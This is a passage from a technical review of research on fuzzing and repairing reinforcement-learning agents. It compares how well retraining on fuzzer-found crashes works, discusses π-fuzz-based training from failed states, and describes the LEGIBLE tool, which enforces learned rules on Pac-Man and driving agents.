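When the same fuzzer was used to generate the retraining data and test the retrained agent, the number of crashes fell by 0% to 41.5%. When different fuzzers were used, it rose in 12 of the 30 combinations. Retraining on data from quality-diversity search gave the largest reduction when the agent was tested with that same search, but random testing found 15.1% more crashes than before retraining, and MDPFuzz found 30.7% more. A developer who tested only with quality-diversity search would have missed these increases.

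Even the 41.5% reduction is weak evidence about the quality of that fuzzer's data. When quality-diversity search was used to test the repaired agents, data from four of the other five methods produced larger reductions. CureFuzz found between 785 and 804 crashes whatever the agent had learned, so it is almost useless for measuring a repair.

Only SeqDivFuzz data reduced the number of crashes found by each of the six methods. The reductions ranged from 2.0% to 79.5% (the paper's text gives 17.5% as the lower end, which does not match its table). Some could easily be due to chance, such as the drop from 85 to 75 crashes found by SeqDivFuzz itself. The reductions under random testing and quality-diversity search are more convincing. Kang and colleagues suggest that SeqDivFuzz data worked well because the tool discards redundant runs, and that CureFuzz data did harm because its crashes were too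 unlike normal conditions. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

Each retrained agent also ran on 1,000 random configurations not used in retraining. The original agent had failed 16 of them. The paper reports the failure rate after retraining and the rate of regressions, which are failures that retraining introduced. The number of original failures that disappeared can be calculated from these figures.

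| Training data | Failures after retraining | New failures | Original failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26 | 20 | 10 |
| MDPFuzz | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| CureFuzz | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| G-Model | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Quality-diversity | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Every retraining removed most of the original failures and created about as many new ones. The totals are too close to rank the fuzzers. Even the rise from 16 failures to 26, with 10 removed and 20 added, is only weak evidence of harm, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. But the first repair on level 1-4 showed the same pattern, which supports the advice of Kang and colleagues to select crash data carefully and check for new failures throughout a repair.

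The crashes may also help warn of a fall. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the last 25 steps before a crash from 25 steps of a successful run. It was right in 93% to 100% of cases, even when the crashes came from a fuzzer that had supplied none of its training data, and its false alarm rate was at most 5.16%. These figures overstate its value as a warning, because a robot may already be falling during those last 25 steps. False alarms would also add up over a run. At a rate of 0.24% per check, 12 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 2.8% of successful runs, while the agent crashes in only 1.6% of runs.

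### Starting training from failed tests

An agent can also practise on failures while it is still learning. In their 2025 workshop paper, Eniser and colleagues combined training with π-fuzz, the framework that detects a fault when an agent does worse in an easier version of a situation. Before training, the fuzzer generates 500 or 1,000 pairs of easier and harder states. The program tests the current policy on these pairs 50 times during training and collects the states in which it finds a fault. Some training episodes then begin in one of these states instead of the normal start. A state that fails several tests appears in the collection several times, so the agent practises on it more often.

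The probability of starting from a failed state depends on how steady the agent's rewards are:

p = α(1 − Δ),

where Δ is now the average change in reward from one episode to the next, after dividing all rewards by the highest, and α is usually 0.5. For rewards of 80, 100 and 90, the changes are 0.2 and 0.1, so Δ is 0.15 and p is 0.425. If the rewards fluctuate more, the agent spends more time on normal starts. (The formula assumes positive rewards. For rewards of −300 and −100, Δ would be 2 and p would be negative, so a program needs a separate rule for such cases.)

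Eniser and colleagues tried practising on failures in six tasks, with five training runs each, and compared policies that earned similar rewards. This clearly reduced the number of faults in Lunar Lander and a highway task, and slightly reduced it in two gridworlds. The results were mixed for a road intersection and a two-legged walker. The method produced somewhat fewer high-reward policies, although the best were as good as before. The researchers suspect that in hard tasks, practising on failures may make an agent quickly forget how to play from the normal start, and that the agent may overfit if there are only a few failures.

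They seem to have counted the remaining faults among the same pairs of states the agents had practised on, so the results have the same weakness as a repair judged by the tests used to make it. Testing on new pairs would show whether the agents had learned something more general. Still, the approach has a practical advantage over the Mario repair because it needs no demonstrations. The agent has to discover the correct behaviour itself, and the method also works with algorithms such as PPO.

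### Correcting an agent with rules

Changing a network can damage what it already does well. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this risk by leaving the network unchanged and overruling some of its decisions. The paper's tool, LEGIBLE, first records 600 episodes of an agent's behaviour and extracts simple rules that describe it. In Pac-Man, one rule is "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". LEGIBLE keeps only rules that match the agent's behaviour at least 90% of the time and apply in at least 1% of situations.

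It then extends each rule to similar situations using metamorphic relations, which describe how a decision should change when the situation changes and have to be written by a person. For Pac-Man, these relations rotate each rule by 90 degrees, so the rule about northern walls also produces rules for the other three directions. The extra rules are useful because an agent may have learned to avoid walls in one direction but not another.

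Finally, LEGIBLE enforces the extended rules while the agent plays. If the rules that apply recommend exactly one action, the agent must take it. Otherwise, LEGIBLE blocks every action that a rule forbids, and the agent takes the remaining action it values most. If the agent earns significantly more reward with a set of rules than without it, the rules have exposed a weakness.

This happened for 8% to 16% of the rule sets in six Pac-Man levels and 5% to 16% in five driving tasks. The 5% is barely above chance, since a rule set with no effect would appear to help in 2.5% to 5% of tests at the significance level used. In three of the driving tasks, randomly generated rules exposed more weaknesses than the extended ones, which suggests that those agents were weak enough for many arbitrary changes to help.

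Tappler and colleagues then combined the rule sets that helped, adding one at a time and keeping each only if it raised the average reward. For the smallest and largest relative improvements in each group of tasks, the table compares the resulting rewards with those of agents trained for twice as long.

| Task | Original agent | With rules | Trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, medium level with capsules | 1,339.6 | 1,601.1 | 1,371.4 |
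| Pac-Man, original level without capsules | 784.8 | 1,194.8 | 796.4 |
| Road intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Fast highway | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |

Rules raised the average reward in all 11 tasks, and by more than longer training did, although the gain at the intersection was within the margin of error. The fourfold increase on the fast highway is remarkable for a method that does not change the network. However, the experiments did not measure whether the agents also became safer.

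The rules need inputs with a clear meaning, such as the direction of the nearest ghost or the distance to another car. The Mario agents see only pixels, so a developer would first have to extract the positions of pits and enemies from the screen. The 2025 experiments also covered only tasks with a short list of actions. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, a poster by Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci about the same tool, lists supporting continuous actions and building the rules into the policy as extensions.
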